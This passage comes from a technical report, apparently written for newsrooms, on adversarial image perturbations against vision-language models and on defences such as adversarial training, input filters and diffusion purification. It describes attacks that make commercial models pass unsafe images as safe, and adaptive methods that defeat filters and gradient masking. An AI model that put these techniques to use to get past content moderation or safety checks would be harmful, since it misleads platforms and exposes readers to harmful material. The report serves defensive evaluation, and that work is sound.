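Attacking moderation requires even less control, because the attacker only has to change one decision. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images from UnsafeBench, a collection that people had already labelled, contained a named type of unsafe content. On average over four categories, the attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 flagged from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged from 65.7% to 1.0%.

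This is in some ways the clearest of the 2026 results, because an attack succeeded when the model classified an image labelled unsafe as safe, rather than when it reached a similarity score. The models also supported their wrong decisions with harmless descriptions of the scene. A moderator who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

The test covered general-purpose models instructed to moderate content, rather than a platform's complete system, which might add specialised classifiers, user reports and human review. But a publisher that relied on such a model alone to screen readers' pictures would have very little protection against this attack. Even without an attack, one model missed about a quarter of the unsafe images and the other about a third.

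### How far to trust the rates

The older evidence of poor transfer was correct about the attacks it tested, but a newer attack transfers far better. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks, one of them from a 2023 test of Google's Bard, on six commercial models. None succeeded on more than 1% of images at the 0.5 threshold. In tests by Jia and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.8, an older attack succeeded on 0.2% of image pairs and the new one on 82.2%. The model, image pairs and scoring were the same, so the difference lies in the attacks. A buyer who ran only the older attacks today would therefore conclude that a vulnerable model was almost immune.

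Attacks can also become less effective as models change. The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Yuan and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 23.4% of images at the 0.5 threshold and 55.4% at 0.3. A company can replace a model or change how it prepares images without telling its customers, so each rate describes a service on the day of the test. Such changes can also make a service more vulnerable, so a newsroom can't assume that a model which resisted an attack in spring will still resist it in autumn.

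Researchers also have an incentive to make their own attack look strong and to put less effort into running their rivals'. In all four papers, the researchers' own attack has the best average result against commercial models, so reruns by other groups are valuable. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% for M-Attack, which another group had developed, and Yuan and colleagues measured 42.1%. For an earlier attack by Jia's group, Jia's group measured 47.4% and Yuan's competing group measured slightly more, 49.2%. The results agree closely even though the two groups used somewhat different sets of open encoders. This makes wholesale exaggeration less likely, though it does not verify the newest attacks.

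Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured much lower success rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than Yuan and colleagues did. At the 0.3 threshold, they measured 9% for M-Attack and 20% for the earlier attack by Jia's group, while Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% and 82.2%. All of these tests used a budget of 16/255. The judge probably doesn't explain the gap, because the keyword matches for the two attacks were also low. The model behind the name may have changed, the two groups may have sent the images differently, or one of them may have made a mistake. The discrepancy matters because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present their own attack, with success of up to 70% on this model, as a large improvement, but the older attacks were already better if Yuan and colleagues' figures are right.

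Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked the automated judge, GPT-4o, against human assessments. Three people assessed 300 outputs without seeing GPT-4o's decisions, and their majority vote matched those decisions in 93.7% of cases. People counted 77.7% of the attacks as successes, compared with 79.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a change of subject at the 0.3 threshold, but it provides little evidence on whether a score of 0.9 separates nearly identical descriptions from merely similar ones.

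A judge that reads only the descriptions can also miss obvious problems. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the four older attacks failed almost everywhere but appeared to succeed on 9% to 16% of images with the open model Gemma 3 27B, and on 4% to 10% even at the 0.9 threshold. The model probably gave the same stock reply to both pictures in some cases, perhaps because an image had failed to load, and GPT-4o correctly rated the replies as alike. Such weak attacks are unlikely to have produced nearly perfect matches on one model alone. Anyone who repeats these tests on their own system should include a check on pairs of unaltered images, which would expose this problem.

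They should also use their own pictures. Jia et al. and Yuan et al. tested images of 224 × 224 pixels, far smaller than a press photograph. Yuan et al. also warn that they did not design their attack for screenshots full of text or for line drawings. Verification desks receive plenty of screenshots, and the captioning results are little guide to how easily someone could alter one.

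## Experiments on adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so it can help even when nobody notices that a picture is altered and the attacker knows about the defence. In the best results so far, a model trained this way keeps a little under half of its captioning score under a strong white-box attack at 8/255, while an undefended model keeps about 1%. But the training method matters a great deal, and one version made a model far worse on ordinary pictures without protecting it.

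### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on correct answers. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

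Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. The program takes a batch of images and starts each one at a random point inside the budget. It attacks the images with the weights fixed, usually for ten steps, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

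Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the sensitivities. A training step with $k$ attack steps therefore takes $k+1$ pairs of passes instead of one, so training with ten attack steps needs about 11 times as much computation. For this reason, developers train against attacks of three to ten steps, although the tests use 100 or even 10,000. A good result in such a test shows that the protection also works against much more thorough attacks than those used in training.

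For a linear classifier, we can solve the inner problem exactly. If the score is $w^\top x$ and the correct label $y$ is 1 or −1, the worst perturbation lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by

$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can shift the score by up to 23.6. Training can reduce this shift only by shrinking the weights. It keeps a weight if the pixel helps the correct answer more than it helps the attacker, so the classifier loses many faint cues. Some of those cues were useful on ordinary pictures, which roughly explains why clean performance tends to fall.

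### A different meaning in fake-news research

Some papers on fake-news detection use "adversarial training" to mean something else. *Fake news detection with GAN-augmented contrastive learning and multimodal attention* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it mainly to mean training two parts of the system against each other, an idea borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). One part extracts features from a post's text and picture, and the other predicts from these features which news event the post concerns. The first part is trained to make the second fail, so that the detector relies less on details of particular events and works better on new ones. This is a sensible goal, but the method provides no protection against altered pixels.

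The system also trains on PGD perturbations with a budget of 4/255, which counts as adversarial training in this report. Wu and colleagues report 85.3% accuracy and a drop of only 1.1% under adversarial conditions. I would be wary of relying on such a small drop without a test using a strong adaptive attack on the pixels, because the system's image network is an ordinary VGG-19 whose weights stay frozen during training. A similar arrangement failed badly in a multimodal model.

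### Retraining only the vision encoder

Retraining only a multimodal model's encoder, and not its language model, takes the least compute. TeCoA and FARE are the usual starting points. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare them closely in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*.

TeCoA uses the fact that CLIP has a text encoder as well as a vision encoder. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog". If $z_c$ is the cosine similarity with the phrase for category $c$, TeCoA trains the vision encoder on

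$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp z_y(x+\delta)}{\sum_c \exp z_c(x+\delta)},$$

where $y$ is the correct category. The training images come from ImageNet, a large collection labelled by category. The labels reward the encoder for recognising a bus but not for preserving the destination on its sign, and a journalist may need the sign.

FARE does without labels. It requires the retrained encoder $f_\theta$ to give an attacked image nearly the same vector as the original encoder $f_{\text{org}}$ gave the clean image:

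$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\text{org}}(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Since the allowed perturbations include $\delta = 0$, this also keeps the vectors of unaltered images close to their old values. The language model therefore receives roughly the kind of input it was trained on, so developers can swap the new encoder into a finished model without further training.

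Nguyen and colleagues measured 44.3% accuracy on ImageNet for TeCoA and 33.3% for FARE, with encoders trained and attacked at 4/255. When they put the same encoders into LLaVA-1.5, FARE had the better COCO caption score both under attack (40.9 vs. 35.3) and on clean images (102.4 vs. 88.3), although the original CLIP encoder scored 115.5 on clean images. FARE is clearly the better choice for captioning, and a high robust score on ImageNet is a poor guide to how well an encoder will caption news photographs.

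Like FARE, Sim-CLIP keeps the encoder's output close to the original CLIP's. Both methods therefore preserve CLIP's existing abilities, but they also limit how far training can move the encoder away from features that attackers can easily manipulate.

### Adversarial pretraining on web data

FARE retrains an ordinary encoder for only two passes through ImageNet. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses AdvXL, a family of public encoders already trained on attacked images. AdvXL's developers first trained the encoders on web data with billions of images, using CLIP's text encoder to match attacked images with text. They then trained the encoders further on attacked ImageNet pictures.

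These encoders produce different vectors from CLIP's, so a language model already trained to work with CLIP can't use them directly. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues built new models with the standard LLaVA procedure, which first trains the projection layer on captioned images and then tunes the projection layer and the language model to follow instructions. This is more work than swapping in a FARE encoder, but the adversarial pretraining, which takes the most compute, is already done.

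They also devised a fairly low-compute test of whether an encoder is suitable. They trained a single matrix to convert the encoder's vectors into CLIP's, then checked how well the converted vectors classified pictures under attack at 1/255. Encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures scored below 60% on every dataset, while the large AdvXL encoders kept much more of their robustness.

Malik and colleagues extended this work in June 2026 and added two encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, that had the web-scale training but not the ImageNet stage. The L version is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and the H version is larger. The table gives their results on unaltered images and under the ensemble attack, the stronger attack that reduced the undefended model's accuracy on VQA v2 to zero. Caption scores are averages of CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k, another set of captioned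 photographs. TextVQA measures how accurately a model answers questions about text in pictures.

| Vision encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16, attacked ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
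| AdvXL-H, web data then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXL-G, web data then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web data only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, web data only | 100.0 | 44.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

AdvXLCLIP-L gains more than 28 CIDEr points over FARE, and its clean score is also higher. The largest web-only encoder shows almost no measured loss on clean captions. This is much better than one would expect from the earlier methods, which lost 12 to 15 points on clean captions and gave much less protection.

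Malik and colleagues conclude that training on both images and text is the critical factor and that scale alone is not enough. I am less sure that the experiment separates the effect of training on both from the effect of scale. Their example of image-only training, ViT-B/16, is a smaller encoder trained on far less data, so it differs in scale too. The comparison between AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-L is more persuasive, because AdvXLCLIP-L did better although it is smaller and had no ImageNet stage. This suggests that further training on category labels can make an encoder worse for captioning.

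The robust caption scores still allow for many mistakes. The model scores 41.6 under attack, compared with 96.1 without an attack. Shuffled captions score about 3, so many of the descriptions produced under attack still fit their pictures. Others can be badly wrong. For example, Wang and colleagues attacked a photograph of a construction crane at 2/255. The model with a TeCoA encoder described a giraffe statue in a city street, and the model with a FARE encoder described a giraffe in front of a building.

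Malik and colleagues also ran the targeted attacks that had almost always succeeded with standard CLIP. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. The models with AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets and still described the pictures well. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 75 image-caption combinations. Even with no successes in 75 independent attempts, a true success rate of up to about 4% would remain plausible.

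### Training the whole multimodal model

If only the encoder is adversarially trained, the language model is never trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues therefore applied the min-max objective to the whole model, with the loss on the complete caption or answer as $\mathcal{L}$. The attack runs through the whole model, but in the main version the encoder stays fixed and training changes only the projection and language model. They used three attack steps at a budget of 4/255 during instruction tuning.

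With the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, this raised the average caption score under the ensemble attack at 8/255 from 41.6 to 43.5. Average accuracy on four question-answering datasets rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. The question-answering gain is more convincing because accuracy improved on all four datasets, by about 5 percentage points on three and about 2 on TextVQA. The caption gain is small for a test with 500 images per dataset, and most of it came from COCO.

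Adversarial training appears to have lowered caption scores on clean images more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an average of 92.1, down from 96.1, but the scores of 112.8 on COCO and 64.8 on Flickr30k average 88.8. If those scores are right, the model lost about 7 points on clean images to gain 2 under attack. The trade-off was better for questions, where clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4% and accuracy under attack rose by more than 4 points. A service that only writes captions may therefore do better with a larger robust encoder, since AdvXLCLIP-H scored higher on both measures without adversarial training of the language model.

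The same training failed when the model had a standard CLIP encoder. On clean inputs, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the ensemble attack, both caption and question scores were practically zero, as they had been before the training. The damage was clearer under weaker attacks. With a single attack at 4/255, the average caption score was 3.3, compared with 9.6 without the adversarial training.

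A likely explanation is that the attacker can still make the frozen encoder represent a picture as almost any scene. If the encoder gives a picture of a street the features of a kitchen, training teaches the language model to write "street" when it receives those features. The easiest way to do this is to rely less on the picture, which would worsen captions of real kitchens and streets without repairing the encoder. Malik and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found the same failure with standard CLIP, so it is probably not specific to their setup.

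Further variations show that more adversarial training is not always better:

- Applying it to the projection stage as well lowered the robust caption score from 43.5 to 42.0, with a gain of only half a point on questions.
- Updating the robust encoder along with the language model reduced the caption score from 43.5 to 35.1. The short training run presumably eroded some of the robustness from the much larger pretraining.
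- One attack step per training step gave 42.1, three gave 43.5 and five gave 42.7, so the additional computation brought no benefit after three.

The protection carried over to other kinds of attack with the same type of budget. The AdvXLCLIP-L encoder also did better than CLIP and FARE in OpenFlamingo, which connects the encoder to its language model in a different way. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one attack or one model design.

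### What it costs to read text in pictures

Average scores can hide a drop in a model's ability to read small text, which is the loss that matters most to a verification desk. Captioning a street scene mainly requires recognising objects, but checking its location may depend on reading a shop name a few dozen pixels wide. Training against small pixel changes may teach an encoder to ignore the faint local details that distinguish small letters.

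The TextVQA results fit this explanation. FARE's average caption score on clean images was 13% lower than CLIP's, but its TextVQA accuracy was 28% lower. For Sim-CLIP, the drops were 15% and 42%. On clean images, the AdvXL-H encoder scored only 21.0% on TextVQA, while AdvXLCLIP-H scored 42.3%, close to CLIP's 42.9%. The main known difference between these two encoders is the ImageNet stage. I think that stage is the most likely cause of the gap, because ImageNet labels name objects rather than the writing on them.

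Web-scale training therefore seems to avoid most of the accuracy loss on clean images, but even AdvXLCLIP-H answered only 17.8% of text questions correctly under the ensemble attack at 8/255. Training the language model on attacked images raised AdvXLCLIP-L's accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 18.4%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 39.0% to 36.3%. A newsroom couldn't rely on any of these models to read a street sign in a picture from a hostile source.

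LLaVA-1.5 is also poor at reading text in images by current standards, so these figures may not predict the loss in a newer model with higher image resolution. They do show that a buyer should ask for a separate test of text reading, because a vendor could truthfully report that a FARE model kept 87% of its captioning score even if it had lost more than a quarter of its ability to answer questions about signs and labels.

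Robust training can also affect how often a model hallucinates when it isn't under attack. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there, standard CLIP averaged 86.4 out of 100. FARE averaged 77.1 and AdvXLCLIP-L 83.4, or 84.8 with adversarial training of the language model. FARE would therefore make some mistakes more common in normal use, when nobody is attacking the system, which is nearly all the time for most newsrooms.

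### The July 2026 methods and repeated measurements

Two methods from July 2026 try to improve encoder retraining without web-scale data. CARE, from Nguyen and colleagues, trains one encoder with TeCoA's objective and another with FARE's. Each learns partly from the other, and a running average of their weights becomes the final encoder. At 4/255, CARE matched FARE's average caption score of 31.9, and its average accuracy on two question-answering datasets was 23.0%, against 20.7% for FARE. On clean TextVQA questions, CARE scored 23.7% and FARE 27.6%.

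DAFT, from Wang and colleagues, replaces category labels with full captions. It adds FARE's distance to a second term, which requires an attacked image to be closer to its own caption than to the most similar caption from another image in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(v, t^{-}) - \cos(v, t^{+}) + a\big).$$

Here $v$ is the vector of the attacked image, $t^{+}$ that of its own caption, $t^{-}$ that of the competing caption, and $a$ a required margin. The choice of competing caption was crucial. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar one instead, the average caption score at 2/255 fell from 41.5 to 6.7, because the model could meet the requirement without learning much. Without test results, a vendor's statement that it used adversarial training is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

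DAFT's average caption score at 4/255 was 32.7, compared with 30.6 for FARE, but its clean score was about 2 points lower. CARE and DAFT are useful improvements for a team with limited hardware. Wang and colleagues trained each encoder on two data-centre graphics cards, and Nguyen and colleagues used four. But gains of 2 points are small compared with the improvement from large-scale pretraining.

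Both groups compared their methods with FARE, so they also provide a partial replication of it. Wang and colleagues retrained it on COCO instead of ImageNet. The table compares their results with those in *Robust-LLaVA*. All three used versions of LLaVA and encoders trained at 4/255, but the attacks and test samples differed somewhat.

| Study | COCO clean, CLIP → FARE | COCO at 4/255, FARE | TextVQA clean, CLIP → FARE | TextVQA at 4/255, FARE |
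|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust-LLaVA* | 126.5 → 117.3 | 35.1 | 44.1% → 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 115.5 → 102.4 | 40.9 | 37.1% → 27.6% | 10.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 121.6 → 107.8 | 45.2 | 45.3% → 26.4% | 9.4% |

All three studies find that FARE improves robustness but makes models worse at reading text, so I would treat both effects as well established for this kind of model. The evidence for large-scale robust encoders is less independent, because the 2025 and 2026 studies, which agree, share several authors. Someone outside that group of authors should attack the published models before a newsroom pays for a system built on them.

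### Attacks outside the training budget

Protection weakens as the attacker's perturbation budget grows, sometimes quickly. Nguyen and colleagues trained FARE at 2/255 and averaged its accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on 13 other datasets. The average was 44.6% under attack at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. TeCoA fell less steeply, from 53.0% to 32.2%. Training FARE at 4/255 instead raised its result at that budget to 32.9%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 70.6% to 65.8%. A developer has to choose a training budget, and accept the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary images, without knowing what budget an attacker will use.

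A model's score depends on the strength of the attack as well as its budget. At 8/255, the model with AdvXLCLIP-L scored 81.0 on COCO against a single attack of 100 steps and 53.1 against the ensemble. Most attacks on commercial models used 16/255, twice the largest budget in these defence tests. Transfer attacks are less precise than white-box attacks, so a model that withstands white-box attacks at 8/255 may well resist many transfer attacks, but a buyer would need to test that directly.

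Visible patches are a different problem, because the training never allows any pixel to change by more than a few steps. The linear classifier shows why a good score against faint perturbations may not indicate robustness to patches. Its absolute weights add up to 1,505. If they are spread evenly, a patch covering 1.2% of the values, about the area in Parekh's captioning attack, can move the score by at most 18. If another classifier had the same total concentrated in a tenth of the values, a patch of the same size placed on those values could move its score by up to 181. A faint perturbation at 4/255 moves the score by 23.6 in both cases, so a test with faint perturbations wouldn't reveal the difference. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows why patches need their own training examples and tests.

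Robust training doesn't address text inserted into an image either, since the model reads such text correctly. A model that could no longer read might resist a false date in the corner of a photograph, but it also couldn't translate a street sign.

All the multimodal models in these experiments received still images, so their scores provide no evidence about the audio transcription that newsrooms use every day. The min-max objective also applies to sound, but someone would have to choose a suitable limit on changes to a recording, then train and test the model. The experiments didn't test video either, which may give an attacker many frames to alter.

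The tests also used LLaVA-1.5 or similarly old open models. Replacing the encoder may be harder in newer designs. Qwen3-VL, for example, passes features from three levels of its encoder to the language model, so a method like FARE would probably have to keep all three stable rather than one final vector.

With a closed commercial model, a newsroom can't replace the encoder or check how the provider trained it. The commercial models tested in August 2026 may have had some adversarial training, but if so, it didn't stop the best transfer attack from succeeding more than half the time. The results for open models are therefore a reason to ask the provider for robust scores, but they don't show that the model a newsroom rents has the same protection.

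## Experiments on input preprocessing

A newsroom that rents a closed model cannot retrain the encoder, but it can alter each picture before sending it to the model. This preprocessing can be used with any model, and the simplest filters need very little computation. However, in a test of six methods on commercial models, an attack still succeeded 58.7% of the time against the best method. Several newer methods lose nearly all their protection when the attacker takes them into account.

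### What simple filters leave behind

We can reuse the linear classifier with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 to calculate how much of an attack gets through a filter. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 could move the classifier's score by 23.6.

Reducing the colour depth means rounding each colour value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits per colour there are 16 levels, which lie 17 steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale. One might expect the rounding to absorb a change of 4 steps, and for about three-quarters of the values it does. But 4 values in 17 cross a rounding boundary and jump by a full 17 steps. If the original values lie evenly between the levels, the average change is

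$$\tfrac{4}{17} \times 17 = 4,$$

exactly what it was before. The classifier adds up all the values, so its score still moves by about 23.6. The picture pays for this with banding in smooth areas such as sky, because only 4,096 colours remain out of 16.7 million.

Median filtering does better. It replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. In a flat area of the picture, the filtered pixel moves in whichever direction most of the nine changes share. If the signs of the weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, this matches the direction the attacker wanted at 63.7% of pixels and opposes it at the rest, which leaves

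$$(0.637 - 0.363) \times 23.6 \approx 6.5.$$

That is a large reduction, but a shift of 5.9 was enough to cut the classifier's confidence from 95% to about 5%. An attacker who changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction would lose less of the shift to the filter. The filter also damages small lettering. A stroke one pixel wide fills only three of the nine positions, so the filter deletes it.

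JPEG compression represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of patterns, from completely flat to finely chequered, and rounds the amount of each pattern. It rounds the finer patterns more heavily because people hardly notice them. At quality 75, the brightness table that most software uses has a rounding step of 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest. Random changes of 16/255 typically alter the amount of the finest pattern by 16, less than half a step, so rounding usually removes that part of the change. Shifting a whole block by 16/255 alters the amount of the flat pattern by 128, or 16 steps, so the shift survives. JPEG therefore removes fine grain well, but an attacker can use coarser patterns instead.

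### Six defences on six commercial models

Jia and colleagues tested these three filters and three more elaborate methods on images sent to six commercial models. Total-variation minimisation produces a smoother image that stays close to the original. ComDefend and DISCO reconstruct the image with trained networks, so they are forms of purification, although neither is a diffusion model. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six models, with 100 image pairs per model and a budget of 16/255.

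| Preprocessing | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth, 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression and colour reduction did little against the strongest attack, as the linear example would suggest. The median filter did about as well as DISCO. The 1.8-point gap between them is about 11 descriptions out of 600, too few to rank one above the other. The median filter also needs no trained network.

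The defences helped less against stronger attacks. DISCO cut the success rate of M-Attack-V2 by 53% but that of the attack by Jia and colleagues by only 31%. One likely reason is that Jia and colleagues computed their perturbations on several copies of each picture with different brightness and white balance. When they left out this step, their attack's success rate without any defence fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. A perturbation that still works after such changes depends less on exact pixel values, so it is more likely to survive a filter the attacker did not know about.

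The absolute attack success rates are probably too high, because the undefended attack did about ten points worse on the full set of 1,000 pairs. But the table also makes the defences look more effective than they are, because it counts an attack as a failure whenever the description no longer resembles the attacker's target, even if the description is still wrong. It also doesn't show how the filters affect ordinary pictures, which matters to a newsroom that filters every upload.

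### Attackers who know about the defence

Jia and colleagues ran the same attacks against every filter, so we can learn little from their test about an attacker who prepares for one filter in particular. Preprocessing is unusually easy to overrate because many filters disrupt the standard attack procedure without making the model more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. With colour reduction, for example, the output stays constant as a pixel value changes, then jumps at the next boundary, so the calculated sensitivity is zero almost everywhere. PGD has no direction to follow and fails, which makes the defence appear perfect, even though the rounding hardly weakened the perturbation in the linear example.

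Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to test such defences properly. If a filter $g$ leaves the picture looking much the same, the attacker can run it normally but ignore it when calculating sensitivities:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

The individual directions are slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors mostly average out. For a defence that alters the picture at random, the attacker averages over many random alterations $t$, using

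$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The resulting perturbation works for most of the alterations the defence might pick, so the defender gains little from keeping the particular choice secret.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted by one leading conference that year, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits set in the original papers. One of the broken defences was a set of input transformations that included JPEG compression and total-variation minimisation, two of the six transformations that Jia and colleagues tested. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% for this defence and for another that resized and padded images at random. By contrast, an adversarially trained classifier got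 47% right on a set of small images at a budget of about 8/255.

They also listed signs of masked gradients that a reader can look for in other people's results: a larger budget doesn't always help the attacker, an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, or an attack with full access doesn't beat one without it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence. If the two do about equally well, the adaptive attack probably doesn't suit the defence. The paper describes results against an attacker unaware of the defence as a sanity check, because such attackers are not hard to defend against.

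Keeping its choice of filter secret gives a newsroom some protection, especially against an attacker with only one chance. But few filters are in common use, and an attacker can average over several of them at once. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with hidden text instructions rather than altered pixels, makes the same criticism of its own field, where many academic evaluations use attacks that ignore the defence even though a resourceful attacker who knew of it would probably design around it.

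### Adding random noise

Malik and colleagues report the most encouraging result for a defence that takes little compute. They added random noise to each picture before passing it to LLaVA-1.5 with its standard CLIP encoder. Without the noise, this model scores almost nothing under their ensemble attack. With it, captioning and question-answering scores under attack rose to levels comparable with those of adversarially trained models, and scores on clean pictures hardly changed. The noise still helped substantially against a stronger attack that, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, averaged its loss over several noisy copies of the image, with a range of noise that covered the defender's.

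Noise would not protect the linear classifier, because uniform noise of up to 16/255 would typically move the score by 0.14, while the perturbation moves it by 23.6. The benefit must therefore come from the nonlinearity of a real encoder. Malik and colleagues found that noise shifts the encoder's output much further for an attacked picture than for a clean one, and that the shift tends to be toward the clean picture's features. With stronger noise, the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the angle between them shrank from about 58 to 45 degrees. White-box perturbations on this model seem to depend on a precise pattern of pixel values that noise disrupts.

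This may also explain why preprocessing looks so much better here than in the test on commercial models. Jia and colleagues built their perturbations to work on several encoders and under different lighting, so those that succeed are already fairly insensitive to small disturbances. Noise was not among their six defences, so a newsroom should test it against transfer attacks of that kind before relying on it.

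Malik and colleagues say that their result doesn't extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers with less knowledge. The distinction is small, because an attacker who has the model's weights and averages over the right range of noise already knows nearly everything. The remaining difference may be mostly effort, such as using more noisy copies at each step. If so, the protection would weaken as computing gets cheaper.

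Noise brought only small gains to an adversarially trained model. The similarity between its attacked and clean features was already about 0.95 and stayed there at every noise level, so there was little room for improvement. Changing the text prompt was much less effective. Malik and colleagues tried warning the model that the picture might be adversarial and putting random words before the question. These changes barely helped the standard model under the stronger attack, although earlier work had reported benefits from them.

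### Purification by a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To purify an image $x$, a defender first adds a chosen amount of noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. The model then removes the noise. The hope is that the added noise drowns the perturbation and that the model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like, does not put it back.

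Choosing $t$ is difficult because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much also destroys real details. The model replaces lost details with plausible ones, so a half-legible shop sign could come out sharp but wrong. Staff on a verification desk can see that a blurred name is unreadable, but an invented one might lead them to the wrong street. For news pictures, this seems worse than any error JPEG compression introduces.

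Purification is also slow. According to *NADD* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, removing the noise can take several hundred steps, each a pass through a large network. This also slows testing. *NADD* measured accuracy on clean images over complete test sets, but ran its adaptive attacks on only 512 images.

Those tests matter because the usual shortcut, ignoring the purifier when calculating sensitivities, is much less effective against diffusion. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the responses of different purifiers. JPEG and simple filters leave an image nearly unchanged, so the shortcut works against them, but diffusion changes even a clean image considerably. That might mean that diffusion is a stronger defence, or only that it is harder to test. The study also found that purifiers rarely recover the original clean image. They more often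 smooth the perturbation or push it in another direction.

The history of DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier, as recounted in *ADBM* (2024), supports the more cautious reading. Computing exact sensitivities through dozens of denoising steps took too much memory, so DiffPure's developers used an approximation, which later researchers found to be flawed. One group then replaced the process with a shorter one that was easier to attack, but this still didn't give the full sensitivities. Another group computed them fully but used too few attack steps or random samples. *ADBM* concludes that the evaluations were still insufficient after these two rounds of correction.

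*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes that the randomness inside these purifiers has raised concerns about gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies purification by compression, describes a group that improved a defence after an attack broke it, then tested the new version only against that attack. A vendor's robustness figure for a diffusion purifier is therefore hard to interpret without details of the attack used to test it. Much of this work concerns classifiers, including tests on images of 32 × 32 pixels, and gives a newsroom little evidence of how well purifiers would protect captions.

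### Asking the question several ways

A defender can change the question instead of the picture. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) use a separate language model to rephrase a question in five ways and split each version into three simple questions, such as whether the picture contains a certain object or what colour it is. The multimodal model answers all 15 questions about the picture. The language model then combines the answers for each version, and a vote among the five results decides the final answer. This method needs no access to the multimodal model's weights, so a newsroom could use it with a commercial model.

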